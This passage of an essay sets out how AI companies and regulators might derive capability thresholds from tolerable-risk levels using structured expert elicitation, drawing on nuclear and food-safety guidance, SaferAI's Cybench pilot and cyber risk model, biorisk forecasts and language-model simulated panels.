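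Isaac Levi replied to Rudner in 1960 that scientists can commit themselves to their discipline's standards of evidence instead of weighing the consequences of error each time. This makes findings more consistent, but a standard that suits ordinary research may be a poor one for judging catastrophic risks. Suppose that in a trial with 100 novices per group, 5% succeed without a model and 8% succeed with one. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, yet the best estimate is that the model raises the chance of success by more than half. The trial would need about 1,050 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. An expert who reported "no significant uplift" from the small trial would be following the convention but would mislead anyone deciding what to do about the model.

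Douglas accepts that values enter science but restricts their role. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she argues that the stakes may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may never count as evidence themselves. If a possible harm would be terrible, an expert may want a larger trial but may not raise the estimated probability of the harm for that reason.

The rule matters because experts' cautious adjustments multiply. In the earlier example of a three-stage attack, 2% of attempts succeeded. If a different expert judges each stage and each raises the estimate by half to be safe, the result is 6.75%, more than three times as high. A decision-maker who then adds a safety margin may not know that the estimate already includes one. Experts should therefore give their best estimate and a range, and leave the margin to the body that sets the tolerance.

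The objection from inductive risk is thus correct that experts cannot produce a figure free of every value judgment. It is much weaker against partial separation, because experts can still avoid making the biggest value judgments for everyone else.

### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

AI companies could use this division by working back from a tolerable risk to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues propose. In the invented example, the tolerance of 2 in 1,000 is the risk threshold, and Level 3 is the capability threshold that follows from it.

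Companies that set capability thresholds without first setting a risk threshold still make a value judgment. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a capability threshold can imply a risk tolerance. A company that puts its threshold at Level 3 has accepted a risk of at least 1 in 1,000, whether or not anyone there considered the number. Koessler and colleagues add that companies that set thresholds this way may unintentionally accept very different risks in different areas, perhaps much more from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

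Setting a tolerance means weighing harms against benefits, safety against the cost of achieving it, and missed dangers against false alarms. In other industries, the acceptable yearly probability of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, in a British standard for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels. The strictest limit is 100,000 times lower than the most lenient, though some of this gap may reflect different activities and benefits. In the invented example, the experts' estimates differ only eightfold between Level 1 and Level 3, so the choice of tolerance could easily matter more than anything the experts disagree about.

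The form of a limit also involves value judgments that are easy to miss. For nuclear accidents, the Dutch authorities reduce the acceptable probability a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. They therefore accept fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones, a preference that can't be derived from the data. The total risk allowed also depends on whether a limit applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. American regulators once allowed 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch, then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same overall. If an AI company applied a tolerance of 0.8 in 1,000 separately to four kinds of disaster, it could be accepting up to about 3.2 in 1,000 in total.

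Choosing a baseline is a question of value, although it looks technical. A company can measure the added risk against a world without AI, or against one in which its competitors' models are already available. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include models they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

The method's main weakness is the uncertainty of its estimates. For rare or unprecedented disasters, Raman and colleagues expect a broad plausible range rather than a clear line. Suppose the best estimate for Level 2 is 1 in 1,000, with a range from 0.3 to 3 in 1,000. If the tolerance is 2 in 1,000, Level 2 is acceptable on the best estimate but unacceptable at the upper end of the range. Somebody has to choose which figure to use, which again means weighing missed dangers against false alarms. Raman and colleagues favour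 a safety margin.

Because risk estimates are poor, Koessler and colleagues propose that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, alongside expert judgment and principles of safe design. A company may keep a capability threshold that seems too lenient if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brings substantial benefits. This is sensible while the estimates are so uncertain, but it leaves a large loophole, because a company that profits from a release would decide whether an inconvenient estimate is reliable. The proposal would be safer if someone outside the company had to approve such exceptions.

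A stated limit may also tempt companies to produce low estimates. One remedy in the proposal is to ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that nobody can steer the total towards a desired result. The assessors would need clear instructions not to add their own safety margins, for the reason explained in the three-stage example.

### Who should answer which question

Domain experts should estimate what would happen, and a body with a mandate should decide what is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the tolerance. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to be set through deliberation among many kinds of stakeholders. The two views are compatible if the regulator decides after such a deliberation. California's SB 53 and, as Anterola and colleagues note, New York's RAISE Act define how severe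 a catastrophic harm is, but neither law sets a tolerable yearly probability. Until one does, a company has to choose its own tolerance and should publish it, making clear that it is a choice.

| Question | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Which harms count, where and over what period? | The body with a mandate, after hearing which harms experts can estimate |
| How likely is each harm at each level of ability? | Domain experts, with a range and reasons |
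| How many people would try to misuse the model? | Government specialists with intelligence on hostile groups, and company staff who see how people use it |
| What is the baseline for comparison? | The body with a mandate |
| How much risk is tolerable for the benefits? | The body with a mandate |
| Should the best estimate or the upper end of the range count? | The body with a mandate |
| At what level of ability does the risk exceed the limit? | Analysts, from the answers above |

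The body should give its answers before it sees which models would cross the threshold. Otherwise it can choose the tolerance to suit the product.

Much of the confusion between fact and value comes from individual words. "Significant" can mean that a difference is unlikely to be chance, that it is large, or that it is large enough to require action. A statistician can settle the first and a measurement can settle the second, but the third involves a value judgment. The companies' cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote use many such words. An earlier Anthropic policy referred to the ability to "significantly enhance" attacks, and Google DeepMind's threshold requires "sufficient uplift".

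A word contains a value judgment if two people who agree on every measurement and probability could still disagree about whether it applies. "Sufficient" is such a word, because whether something is sufficient depends on its purpose. Replacing such a word with a quantity allows the work to be divided. Experts estimate the probabilities that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to at least 8%, at least 15% and at least 30%. The body with a mandate then decides which of these increases requires new safeguards, and how sure it needs to be that the model provides that increase.

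## Choosing the panel and wording the questions

Organisers must decide who will answer the factual questions and exactly what to ask them. Both choices can change the result, and two regulators have published detailed advice on them. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) sets out a nine-step procedure acceptable to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They wrote it for the Department of Energy, which was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for nuclear waste. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published the other guide, *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014).

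In both guides, subject specialists make the estimates and other people run the panel. The NRC guide has "generalists", who know what the estimates are for, and "normative experts", who know probability theory and the psychology of judgment. These two groups choose and train the subject specialists and work with them to break the problem into smaller questions.

Kotra and colleagues also warn against using a panel as a way to avoid collecting data. An AI company that could run a test in a week should not ask experts to guess the result. The NRC's newer *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) describes similar occasions for elicitation: when the data are sparse or do not apply, the uncertainty is great, or the issue is too complex to model accurately.

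### How many experts

EFSA recommends at least five experts. It also cites Willy Aspinall, who found across more than 20 panels that 8 to 15 experts were enough, and that adding more raised the cost without changing the findings much. A workshop where experts meet and discuss works best with about six to ten, while a written Delphi can take more.

Returns diminish because experts share some of their errors. If each expert's estimate has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of *n* experts is

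$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Suppose each expert's estimate has a typical error (σ) of 10 percentage points, and the correlation between any two experts' errors (ρ) is 0.3. Averaging five experts' estimates reduces the error to 6.6 points, ten to 6.1 and twenty to 5.8. Adding more experts can't reduce it below 5.5, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If the experts come from more varied backgrounds and ρ is only 0.1, five of them have an error of 5.3 points, which is better than an unlimited number from the first group. Nobody knows ρ for a real panel, but organisers with a limited budget should look for experts with varied backgrounds before they try to recruit a larger panel.

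### Which kinds of expertise

EFSA suggests drawing up a matrix of the knowledge a panel needs and the kinds of people who have it, and marking each item as essential or desirable. In its worked example, about a bacterium in imported food, the panel includes inspectors and an importer as well as a microbiologist and a food scientist, because experience of handling the food matters more than theory about the bacterium. The importer advises on transport but need not give estimates, because they may never have measured contamination.

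A similar matrix for AI thresholds might look like this:

| Knowledge needed | Biological panel | Cyber panel |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | AI evaluators who test models on biology tasks | AI evaluators who test models as hacking agents |
| What an attack requires | Specialists in past weapons programmes, working virologists | Penetration testers, investigators of real intrusions |
| Where novices fail | Laboratory instructors | Trainers of junior testers |
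| What stops an attack | Biosecurity and public-health staff, companies that screen DNA orders | Network defenders, incident responders |

An AI evaluator may know that a model writes a correct laboratory protocol but not how often beginners ruin the cell culture. A virologist will know that but may not have used a recent model. A panel without defenders can easily forget that the target of an attack will respond.

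Not everyone has to answer everything. In the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues, for instance, an attacker can get into a network either by phishing (tricking an employee) or by exploiting a software flaw. The chance of getting in by at least one route is

$$1 - (1 - p_{\text{phish}})(1 - p_{\text{flaw}})$$

If phishing specialists give their route a 0.3 probability of success and software specialists give theirs 0.2, the probability that at least one route works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44, though nobody on the panel had to estimate it. The formula assumes that the routes are independent. Companies with careless employees may also be slow to fix their software, in which case 0.44 is somewhat too high.

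### Nominations, conflicts of interest and secrets

EFSA's organisers start from databases and recent publications, then ask the people they find to suggest others. This "snowballing" tends to produce a panel of people who know each other, so EFSA advises asking each person to name someone they disagree with. Kotra and colleagues suggest seeking nominations from academies, professional societies, industry and public interest groups, then applying five criteria. Experts should have the necessary knowledge, have shown that they can apply it, and together represent diverse views. They must also agree to put their names to their judgments and to disclose conflicts of interest.

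The NRC guidance doesn't disqualify experts for having a conflict of interest. Kotra and colleagues reason that in a small field most knowledgeable people have worked for one of the interested parties. They want written disclosures on the record and a panel in which other members balance those with conflicts. They were responding to critics who had faulted the Department of Energy for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors. EFSA publishes its experts' declarations of interest, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency has its own rules for choosing working groups.

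AI is a similarly small field. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would remove many of the people who know the models best. A panel could instead limit the number of members with developer ties and publish its estimates with and without their answers. If the two results are close, their conflict of interest made little difference. Under the NRC guidance, promoting a social or political agenda is also a conflict, so the same rule should cover campaigners for stricter regulation.

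Classified knowledge is harder to accommodate. Some weapons specialists can't explain their reasoning in public, and some may not want to be named. EFSA also wants all experts to have the same briefing, which is impossible if only some of them have security clearance. A cleared subpanel could answer the few questions that depend on secret evidence and pass only its probabilities to the other experts. Its records can cite restricted documents, as Kotra and colleagues require, so that a cleared reviewer can check them. A second group could answer the same questions from open sources, which would show the public roughly how much the secret evidence matters.

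### Does status predict accuracy?

Organisers naturally look for the most eminent people. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether status predicts performance, using six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants described their careers to each other, then privately rated how well everyone, including themselves, would answer factual questions in their field. They then answered five to ten questions whose answers the researchers knew.

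The participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85, and were close even among people who had heard only a one-minute introduction. Peers gave higher ratings to those with more years of experience.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between a person's peer rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the group discussed the questions, and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards. A negative correlation means that higher-rated people were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but the groups were small, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant. The average after discussion was about −0.2, so higher-rated people may be slightly more accurate. But a correlation of that size would explain only about 4% of the variation in accuracy,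 too little to help choose between two candidates.

Self-rated expertise is unlikely to do better, since it closely follows peer ratings. The study counted publications, not citations, so it does not directly test Kotra and colleagues' suggestion that organisers look at how often other scientists cite a candidate. Citations may still be a reasonable way to find candidates.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar results for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Participants' title, age and type of employer made no clear difference. The 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who had not, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. Some grounding in the subject therefore seems to matter, but prestige adds little beyond that.

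Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate experts is to test them. A clue that is easier to get is how often candidates find out whether their judgments were right, which EFSA asks about in its candidate questionnaire. Penetration testers usually learn within days whether an intrusion worked. Specialists in biological weapons almost never get such feedback, so organisers should be more cautious about their confidence, however distinguished they are.

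The workshop results also support using a panel instead of one eminent adviser. In nearly every workshop, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as its most highly regarded member, or more accurate.

### The OECD's attempt to rate AI abilities

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic and education policy, has tried to measure what AI can do by using expert panels. In its AI and the Future of Skills project, computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for people. According to Baret, Révai and colleagues, experts met for two days for a 2016 pilot to discuss the 113 questions of an adult skills test, while later rounds mostly combined an online survey with a three-hour online meeting.

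The project first relied on a core group of 10 to 15 experts, then tried to recruit many more by contacting 170 experienced computer scientists. Of these, 44 replied and 18 completed the survey. The team randomly assigned those who were interested to be offered an €800 fee, co-authorship of a report, both or neither. More than half of those offered only the fee finished the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. Experts in industry were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy. The smaller group's combined answers were similar to the larger group's, so the extra recruitment added little.

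The experts also interpreted the task in different ways. The original instructions told them to imagine a development team with one year and $1 million, a budget some thought unrealistic. Some experts judged whether a system could answer these particular questions, while others judged whether it had the broader ability behind them. The researchers added a guide to the test and sample questions, asked experts to imagine one system that would answer all the questions, and eventually dropped the budget. These changes helped, but the experts still had to talk to each other to clear up the remaining misunderstandings.

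Agreement remained poor. It improved for literacy questions but not for numeracy, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was generally low. Yet in the meetings the experts largely agreed about what AI could do. They often said how they would change their ratings, but none went back to the survey to change them, so the recorded ratings still showed disagreements that the discussion had resolved. Burgman and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting second answers before the workshop ended.

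The OECD team eventually turned to direct measures, such as benchmarks and competitions, which its experts had already been citing. Experts now mainly select and interpret benchmark and competition results and help build scales of AI ability, though the team still sees a use for their judgments where no direct measure exists. Panels on capability thresholds should likewise rely on tests where they exist and save their estimates for what an attacker could achieve.

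### From a vague question to an answerable one

Suppose organisers ask a panel whether a new model can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", as in OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. One expert imagines a small manufacturer and says yes, while another imagines a bank and says no. They may still agree that the model could automate an attack on the manufacturer but not on the bank.

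An answerable question fixes the actor, the resources, the time allowed, the defences, the number of attempts and the meaning of success. For example:

> Consider 100 companies with about 500 employees each. Each installs security updates within 14 days, requires two-step login and has staff monitoring its network day and night. For each company, a person with no security training gives the model the company's name, tells it to steal a particular file and gives no further help. The model has freely available attack software, a budget of 100 million tokens and 72 hours. It makes one attempt on each company. In how many of the 100 will it copy the file to an outside computer before the defenders shut it out?

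All the figures are illustrative, and the experts should help choose them before the first round. Somebody could in principle build such networks and count the successes, which meets EFSA's requirement that the quantity be observable. The wording also separates two kinds of uncertainty. The count out of 100 allows for some companies being easier to attack than others, and the range an expert gives around that count shows how unsure the expert is about the model. EFSA's example asks about a single food consignment, so its experts have to combine the differences between journeys with their uncertainty about the bacterium.

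OpenAI's threshold has no baseline, so the panel needs to answer only once. For a threshold based on uplift, it would answer twice, once assuming the model's help and once assuming none. The other half of OpenAI's definition, on finding and exploiting flaws, needs its own question, since EFSA advises against asking about two things in the same question.

Because the question is so precise, the answer applies only to companies like these. Two more versions, one with weaker defences and one with stronger, would show how much the estimate depends on the defences. The body with a mandate then decides how many successes out of 100 are too many.

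Organisers should then try the question on one or two experts and ask them to explain it in their own words. Participants misread questions even in a pilot study based on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

### Anchoring, order effects and overconfidence

People who have just seen a number tend to give an answer close to it, an effect called anchoring. EFSA therefore advises leaving specific numbers out of questions where possible. It breaks this advice in its own example, which gives the level of bacteria in the food at the border as 100 units per gram and asks for the level on arrival in the same units. A cyber question has to include numbers for the defences and the time limit, but it can leave out sample answers and earlier estimates. Experts can also anchor on their own best guess, so Kotra and colleagues recommend asking about the extremes as well.

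Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. Burgman and colleagues used a four-step format to counter this. Experts give the lowest realistic value, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally the probability that the true value lies within their range. Organisers can then convert all the ranges to the same confidence level. For example, an expert might give a range of 10 to 40 successes, with a best guess of 25 and 60% confidence. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the equivalent 80% range is about 2 to 48. Practice questions with known answers also help, because experts can see how often their ranges miss the true value.

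Order effects arise when one question influences the answer to the next. An expert who has just estimated the success rate with the model may adjust that figure slightly to get the rate without it, instead of thinking afresh. Organisers can give half the panel one question first and half the other, then compare the two groups. For longer sets of questions, they can randomise the order for each expert. EFSA warns that people answering a written questionnaire can look ahead and revise earlier answers, so it is better to use software that shows one question at a time and locks each answer until the round ends.

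## Running a Delphi-style elicitation

Once the panel and the questions are ready, the organisers have to collect the answers. They want experts to learn from each other without simply following whoever is most senior or speaks first. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for this purpose in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe its usual steps:

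1. Every expert reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with written reasons, without consulting the others.
2. A facilitator circulates a summary of where the experts agree and disagree, including the outliers' reasons but no names.
3. The experts revise their estimates in light of the summary.
4. The facilitator repeats the second and third steps until the answers settle.

Because the summary is anonymous, a junior specialist can contradict an eminent one, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment. Working in writing also allows very large panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. The main drawback is the time required, since an AI company with a new model may have only weeks. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, and a risk assessment of five American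 nuclear plants occupied several hundred experts over several years.

The IDEA protocol is a shorter version with two rounds of estimates. Experts first investigate the evidence and each make an initial estimate. They then discuss their answers as a group and make a final estimate on their own. The organisers combine the final estimates with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. Suppose four experts put the chance of a successful attack at 10%, and a fifth, who once investigated a similar attack, puts it at 60%. If the fifth expert misread the question, the discussion should reveal it. If not, the decision-maker needs to know that one well-informed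 person thinks the attack is six times as likely to succeed as the others do. If the panel had to agree on one figure, it might settle on 12%, and the decision-maker would not see the 60% estimate.

IDEA gives up some of Delphi's anonymity, since people in a discussion know who is arguing for what. Participants make their final estimates individually, which limits the pressure to conform but does not remove it.

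### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried the IDEA protocol on a question about AI capabilities in early 2025. It used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that records the fastest human team's time on each. Murray and colleagues treated this time as a measure of difficulty and chose five exercises with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. Only four of the 40 had taken longer.

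For each exercise, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one a language model could solve. They then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would create working malware for an attack on a large company. In the scenario, the group had already completed the earlier stages of the attack and had full access to the model's abilities, so the estimates did not account for safeguards. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without a model, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. This gave everyone the same baseline, but they could also anchor on it.

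The researchers invited twenty specialists in AI and cybersecurity, and eleven accepted. Two of these could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people who had misread the question. This left the answers of only five people for the three hardest exercises.

The two-hour workshop took place online. The organisers split the experts into two groups so that everyone would have a chance to speak, and put people from the same organisation in different groups. In each 15-minute exercise, the experts spent seven and a half minutes reading the material and making an estimate, five looking at each other's estimates and discussing them, and two and a half revising their own. The table gives the average final estimates, calculated from the individual answers the researchers published.

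| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of that time, and 40–65% with a model that solves practically all of Cybench.

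Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. It also thought the harder exercises came close to real malware development. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model effectively. The groups had the same information about what the model could do but disagreed about what success in an exercise shows, so more exercises of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. The researchers recommend trials that directly measure how much a model helps people.

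The discussions helped within each group. One member of Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest exercise from 75% to 30% after the discussion. In Group A, the range of estimates for the fourth exercise narrowed from 40–60% to 55–60%. But the groups discussed the exercises separately, so nobody in Group A had to answer Group B's main argument before giving a final estimate. A joint session at the end would have been an easy improvement, though it would have spoiled the comparison between the groups, which helps show whether another panel would give the same answers.

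Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. However, the three members of Group A who completed the session lowered their average estimate from 42% to 39% between the second and third exercises, and one of them explained that the third was more tedious than creative. Since every expert saw the exercises in the same order, the pilot cannot show how much of the overall rise came from that order.

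The question was also too vague. Participants asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had and how well they could use a model. They were unsure whether the model could solve the exercise once or every time. SaferAI's later work defines "can solve" as succeeding in more than nine attempts out of ten.

Estimates like these can still yield a capability threshold. Suppose the body with a mandate will tolerate at most a 45% chance of success at this step. If the estimates rise in a straight line between the exercises, the whole panel's average reaches 45% at a solution time of about three and a half hours. A model that could reliably solve exercises of that difficulty would need stronger safeguards. Group B's average never reaches 45%, so by its estimates even a model that reliably solved the hardest exercise would not need them.

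Models have improved a great deal since the pilot. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024 and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet later solved about 20%. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55–60%. In 2026, two models completed the 32-step network attack described earlier, which is a more realistic test than a set of separate exercises. The pilot's 30–35% estimate is therefore out of date for current models, and its figures for a model that saturates the benchmark are probably more relevant now.

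### SaferAI's six-step risk model

Creating malware is only one step in an attack. In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for estimating the harm from whole attacks, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For each type of attack, it estimates the expected yearly damage as

$$E[\text{damage}] = A \times F \times P \times D$$

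This is the formula of Anterola and colleagues, with *D* for the damage from a success and the yearly number of attempts split into the number of attackers (*A*) and the attempts each one makes (*F*), because AI could both attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster. The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories in SaferAI's cyber example allow 560 combinations, which the researchers narrowed down to nine by dropping unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, among others.
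2. Break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate each part without AI, using past incidents, statistics and the advice of a specialist.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts, under the IDEA protocol, to estimate each part for models at about five levels of ability.
6. Combine the estimates in a computer simulation to obtain a range for the total damage.

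In the second step, splitting the attack into small parts makes estimation easier for experts and shows which part AI helps with most. But when the parts are very small, each expert may imagine a different way of carrying out the attack, and the combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. The researchers therefore stop splitting when good data exist on how often a stage succeeds but not on how attackers get through it.

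For the third step, the researchers tested whether a specialist would check the baseline or just approve it. They gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about large errors, but they tested only one person, and smaller errors could be harder to spot.

Trials of how much a model helps people would be better evidence than benchmarks for the fourth step, but SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap and can be repeated on every new model. For its cyber scenarios, it considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept Cybench and BountyBench, the latter of which consists of flaws found in real software. Neither tests how well a model can deceive people, although some of the scenarios depend on that.

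Simply multiplying the experts' best guesses would give the wrong total in the sixth step. A best guess is the value an expert considers most likely, and the average is higher if the possible values stretch much further upwards than downwards. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculates the average as

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values, which the researchers fit to the expert's range and stated confidence. With a best guess of 100 attackers and limits of 50 and 450, the average is 150.

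In each run, the simulation picks one expert and draws every value from that expert's answers. This preserves correlations between answers to different questions. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 200 with a 20% chance. Their totals are 10 and 40 successful attacks, or 25 on average. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average chance of success gives only 22.5, because averaging each answer separately loses the link between the two higher answers, which came from the same expert.

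### Results from the nine cyber scenarios

Murray and colleagues then applied the method to nine cyber scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, could require 50 estimates from each expert, with a range and reasons for every estimate. The researchers therefore used human experts only for this scenario and used a language model to simulate the experts for the other eight.

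The human experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. Some answers looked careless. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer at every level of ability.

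The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, but it ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This suggests that the experts' ranges did not all mean the same thing, though it doesn't test accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

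The best models of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. None of the four factors in the formula was the main cause in every scenario. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states.

These decreases are probably somewhat misleading. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone lowers the average. If the range in the earlier example narrows from 50–450 to 80–120, the average falls from 150 attackers to 100, although the best guess hasn't changed.

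The models also leave out any new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now. They published the figures mainly so that other experts can say which ones they dispute.

### Updating the estimates with new evidence

An elicitation records what experts thought on a particular day, but evidence about AI models keeps arriving. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 proposal from Berkeley, recommends storing experts' judgments in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain, such as whether a model can find a certain kind of flaw, and arrows show which points affect which others. Each point has a table of probabilities that depend on the points leading to it. The paper suggests starting with experts' assumptions and correcting them as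 observations come in.

The correction uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose experts give a model a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. They also think that a model with the ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and one without it 30% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.43$$

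The network then updates the estimate of harm to reflect this change. If the estimate exceeds the tolerable level, the company can act without convening a new panel.

SaferAI's models are already simple Bayesian networks. A user can enter a benchmark score and read off the expected damage, but can't use the networks for every inference in the other direction, such as estimating how likely one stage of an attack is to have succeeded given that another did.

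A fuller network requires many more answers from experts. If a point depends on three yes-or-no factors, experts must estimate eight probabilities, one for each combination. With six factors, they must estimate 64. SaferAI linked each part of an attack to a single benchmark partly to avoid this growth. The Berkeley proposal leaves open whether to build one large network for many thresholds or a separate one for each class of threshold. Starting with separate networks seems better, because experts could check a small one by hand.

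### Asking directly about the harm

Organisers could also skip the separate stages and ask experts how much harm to expect from a model with certain abilities. One reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed in a comment that cybersecurity experts would give better answers if they saw a list of everything a model could do and estimated the yearly risk. This lets experts use knowledge that does not fit into any one stage, but if two experts disagree, it is much harder to find out why. A panel could answer both kinds of question, and a large gap between the results would show an error in the detailed risk model or in the experts' overall impression.

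In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then estimated it again assuming that language models had reached certain levels of performance, and under different safeguards.

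The median expert initially put the yearly risk of an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% under several hypothetical AI capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Assuming 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. A body that tolerated a yearly risk of at most 1% would have to require stronger safeguards before a model reached that level of capability.

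Such an answer may reflect more than the effect of the capability itself. An expert told to assume that models match virologists by 2028 may conclude that AI has progressed quickly in general, and that other dangerous tools have become available too. Some of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% could come from these changes. To isolate the effect of one model, organisers would have to ask experts to compare two worlds that differ only in whether people can use it.

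Nobody can check the epidemic forecasts directly, but the Forecasting Research Institute tested its forecasters on a related question. In mid-2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters (people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate) predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic. Once they had also seen each other's forecasts, the range of their estimates narrowed notably.

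The forecasters also said they would expect the risk of an outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found that models made people five times as successful. This estimate is useful for setting a threshold because it connects something researchers can measure to the harm itself. A body willing to accept at most a doubling of the risk could set the threshold at a fivefold uplift, though it would still be relying on the forecasters' judgment for that connection.

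*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses the same kind of question for worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer. When respondents assumed that the AI capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small, and the respondents disagreed about which safeguards or release policies would reduce the risk most. Their estimates are a reason to test models for the capability, but they do not settle what a company should do if a model has it.

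### Language models as panellists

Panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. Lorenz and Fritz use a model to play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a network defender and an intelligence analyst. Each simulated expert reads the evidence and gives an estimate with reasons. Another copy of the model, acting as mediator, summarises the answers without names, and the experts then revise their estimates. The procedure is cheap enough to rerun whenever the evidence changes.

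Nobody knows the true risk of an attack that has never happened, so the researchers first tested the simulated experts on questions with known answers. They removed one result from a set of AI systems' scores on a security benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the rest. The table shows the panel's average error, in percentage points, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The last column gives the error from predicting the average of the other systems' scores.

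| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
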